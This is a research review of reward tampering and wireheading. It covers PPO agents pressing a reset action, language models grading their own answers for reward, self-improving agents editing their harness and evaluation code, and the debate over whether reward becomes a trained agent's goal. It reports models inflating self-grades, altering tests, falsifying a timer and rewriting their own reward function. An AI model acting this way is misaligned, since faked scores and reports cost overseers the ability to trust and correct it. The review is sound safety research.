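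The agents trained for two million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO usually rescales its learning signals to a common size within each batch, and Metoyer trained agents with and without this rescaling. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training.

| Task | Growth of each need per step | Rescaling | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
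|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Key, door and goal | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Key, door and goal | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Key, door and goal | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Key, locked door and ball | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

These agents' choices among the seven actions remained close to random, so it would be misleading to say that they learned to tamper. An agent acting at random would press the reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when they grew faster. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and most episodes ran nearly to the time limit. Metoyer prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task while its rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

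The agents collected 93% to 96% of the 0.75 available from their needs. Their total return was about 0.7, less than half of what the best route would have earned.

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. Even a random agent presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs low and earns most of the cap. Relief then depends mainly on pressing the reset, so it no longer guides the agent towards the key and the door. The reward for reaching the goal is rare and competes with the immediate reward from each press. In the main task, 79 of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 27,000 steps, but the agents didn't learn from it.

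### Charging for each reset

The reset was worth very little to an ideal agent. On a smaller, simplified grid with slowly growing needs, the best policy gained only about 0.012 by using it, and stopped using it once each press cost more than 0.0114. Metoyer then charged the learning agents for each press:

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
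| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1, agents in seven of the 20 runs still pressed at least once per episode, but all of them solved the task. They learned more slowly than agents that had no reset action.

With the task reward alone, PPO solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the reward for needs raised this to 20 runs when the agent had no reset, but lowered it to 1 when a free reset let the agent satisfy that added reward directly.

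Designers can easily penalize tampering when it is a labelled action in a simulation, but this is harder when they have to detect it. Uesato and colleagues trained agents against a tampering detector, and the agents learned to tamper without setting it off.

### Predictions that failed

Metoyer recorded predictions before each round of experiments, and nine of the 23 hypotheses failed. Several concern "farming", in which an agent, without needing a reset action, repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to relieve the same need, much as a robot might empty its bag and sweep up the same dust.

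| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| At a price of 0.1, most agents keep pressing and few solve the task | 7 of 20 runs kept pressing, and all 20 solved it |
| At least 20% of the runs that found the goal and later failed had partly learned the task first | 7 of 77 had (9%) |
| Rescaling increases the number of runs with repeated pressing | Every run pressed repeatedly, with or without rescaling |
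| Farming also appears in the second task | No run was farming at the end of training |
| Farming takes hold before agents find the goal, so starting them near the goal reduces it | 10 of 20 runs farmed, against 9 of 20 without this help |
| One formula for the temptation to farm predicts how many runs will do it | Changing the discount factor or the size of the reward did not have the predicted effect |
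| Larger rewards for needs increase farming, and rescaling removes the effect | Without rescaling, no run farmed at any size of reward |
| Agents that earn each reward only once per episode do not farm | The measure counted all 10 runs as farming, because it mistook aimless behaviour for farming |
| Needs that grow back speed up learning | They did not |

The second row changed Metoyer's account of the main result. Most agents never learned the task, so they did not abandon it for the reset.

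Farming also earned the agents less reward than they could have earned by going to the goal. In the runs with the fastest-growing needs, farming kept the need to grasp low but left the other two needs near their maximum, so the agents earned between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode from their needs. At the same growth rate, the best routes to the goal earned at least 1.2 in total, including the reward for reaching it.

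These results come from two small tasks and essentially one configuration of PPO. The reset was always within reach, which is rarely true of the reward mechanism in a real machine.

### Rewards found by search

After designing the reward for needs by hand, Metoyer asked in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) whether an automated search would find a more robust one. Each candidate had four needs, for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Three numbers described each need: its weight in the total drive, how much an event relieved it, and how fast it grew back. The searches tried 240 combinations of these twelve numbers and scored each by how well agents learned two tasks with it. An evolutionary algorithm chose half of the combinations, favoring numbers close to its earlier successes, and the other half were random.

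Metoyer measured learning by the average success rate over all of training. On a third task that the search had not used, the reward that the evolutionary algorithm selected scored 0.457, compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone. The earlier hand-designed reward scored 0.768 on this task, but Metoyer had specified in it which key and door events mattered.

The search had never included a reset action. When Metoyer added one to the key-and-door task, the score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4. In separate runs, the task reward alone scored 0.286. Metoyer had predicted the drop before training, because all four weights were positive and pressing the reset at the start would yield 0.64, the most this reward could give in an episode.

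A search can select against a weakness only if the weakness affects the candidates' scores. Metoyer suggests including any exploits designers can anticipate and testing candidates on tasks with different structures. This wouldn't help with an exploit nobody has thought of. Modification-Considering Value Learning has a related limit, since it became less reliable as conditions differed more from its seed data.

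### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly have language models grade their own answers during training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when that grade is also the model's reward.

Africa and Ting first prove a simple result. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can always take an action that pays 1, and honest work pays at most *r* per step, with *r* below 1. Tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one step and then tampering is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

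1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*

so tampering is always better. If honest work pays at most 0.8, each honest step costs the agent at least 0.2, however patient it is. Metoyer's reset does not meet the conditions, because it pays nothing when the needs are already at zero.

They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

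| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | Accuracy, ignoring the grade |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

For summaries, accuracy meant how closely the wording matched a reference summary. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, its accuracy was about 0.20.

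Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.55 when the grade didn't set the reward, so the models were overconfident even without that incentive. Linking grades to reward raised inflation by about 0.37, to about 0.92. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. When the grade didn't affect the reward, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

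A model that gives itself full marks can still answer correctly. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. But the reward depends only on the grade the model chooses, so nonsense graded 1 gets the same reward as a correct answer graded 1. The danger is that training no longer gives the model any reason to be accurate.

The experiment made tampering unusually easy, since the model only had to write a higher number. Denison and colleagues had set a harder test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks with exploitable flaws, then gave them a chance to modify their own reward function. Some models did this without being directly trained to, but in fewer than one trial in 500.

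### Self-improving agents that change how they are tested

Some newer systems improve by rewriting their harness, the software around a language model. The harness runs and tests the model, records the results and selects which version to keep, so an edit can raise a version's score without making it better at the task.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined published records from five systems. Four of them rewrite their own agents or harnesses. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system that edits only its workspace and settings. An iteration is one round of changes:

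| System | Iterations with at least one finding of tampering | Findings per iteration | Where many of the findings occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running the agent (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording results (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running the agent (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) |

These rates cover every kind of harness tampering, not only changes to evaluation code. In HyperAgents, changes to evaluation code made up 59% of 425 findings, or about 250.

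Tampering often survived later rounds of selection. In HyperAgents and DGM, some of the tampering found in the first ten iterations was still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 findings of tampering in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. A system that keeps whichever version scores highest has the same weakness as the clone trials in Miles's experiments, because a version can win with a false score.

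The rates in the table are estimates because the auditor was itself a language model. When Wang and colleagues planted known examples in real changes, the auditor found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If one iteration contained ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. Ordinary harmless edits may be flagged less often than the planted ones, which closely resembled tampering. Because the auditor both missed tampering and raised false alarms, the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table.

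In the audit, an edit counts as tampering if it breaks a requirement, such as the rule that a stored result must match the actual one, even if the edit was accidental or didn't improve the score. The findings therefore show that these systems often compromise their own tests, but not that any of them was trying to get a higher reward.

### Whether training makes reward the goal

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason a trained agent might leave its reward alone even if it knew how to raise it. Suppose engineers press a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these are mostly about rubbish and bins. When the robot later learns about the button, it has no established tendency to seek it. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would strengthen the habit of pressing it, and the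 robot would then put less rubbish in the bin.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the robot earns a reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, an agent that wants tidy rooms scores as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make this their main goal. Mathematical guarantees that a learner will find the reward-maximising policy do not settle the question, because they typically require the agent to try every action often enough, which a real robot will not do.

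The argument has an exception that applies to Metoyer's agents. If a robot happens to press the button early in training, the reward reinforces button-pressing. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. Metoyer's agents had access to the reset from their first step, when they were still acting at random.

Critics think the argument covers too few systems. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is planning agents, such as those in *AIXIjs*, which calculated expected reward and acted on the result. Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward.

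Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes it during training. Reward can be a goal in the second sense without being one in the first. If an agent stops learning after training, the measure no longer shapes it while it pursues those states, but if it keeps learning, both processes happen at the same time.

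Turner returned to the question in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. Language models often find unintended ways to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers into a program. Turner counts this as exploiting a badly specified task, not as pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, and cites the low rate of tampering that Denison and colleagues found. But Turner concedes that a language model already knows what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022.

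A commenter on that post wondered whether models might learn to maximise reward if coding tasks gave graded scores instead of a pass or fail. The commenter also recalled an AI that was asked to make a program faster and falsified the timer instead. This looks more like tampering with the measurement than exploiting a loose specification.

Behaviour alone usually can't settle such cases, because a model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that pursues the task itself act alike whenever the grader rewards the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by training a model on artificial documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader preferences in these documents conflict with what users or developers want, and the researchers measure how often the model follows each. The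 tendency to follow the grader generally rose during reinforcement learning. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33%, and it was 86% after the researchers deliberately trained the model to exploit its rewards.

This is the strongest evidence here against the view that reward only shapes an agent. The models changed their behaviour because of what they believed the grader wanted, even when that conflicted with what their users or developers wanted. The self-grading experiment is weaker evidence about motives, because higher grades brought higher rewards, and training would have strengthened the habit of giving high grades whether or not the models wanted reward.

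Metoyer's results support part of Turner's position. Agents that learned by policy gradient did not become reward maximisers, and they earned less than half of the available reward. But this didn't make them safe, because they kept using the reset and failed at their task. An agent that maximised the same reward would have used the reset once or twice and then gone to the goal.

Turner's test for a reward optimiser is stricter than any of these experiments. The agent must choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings. It must do so by interfering with the reward signal, after ordinary training that did not teach it to seek reward. The 86% result does not meet this standard. The researchers had trained that model to exploit its rewards, and they measured whether it followed the grader's preferences, not whether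 it tampered with the signal.
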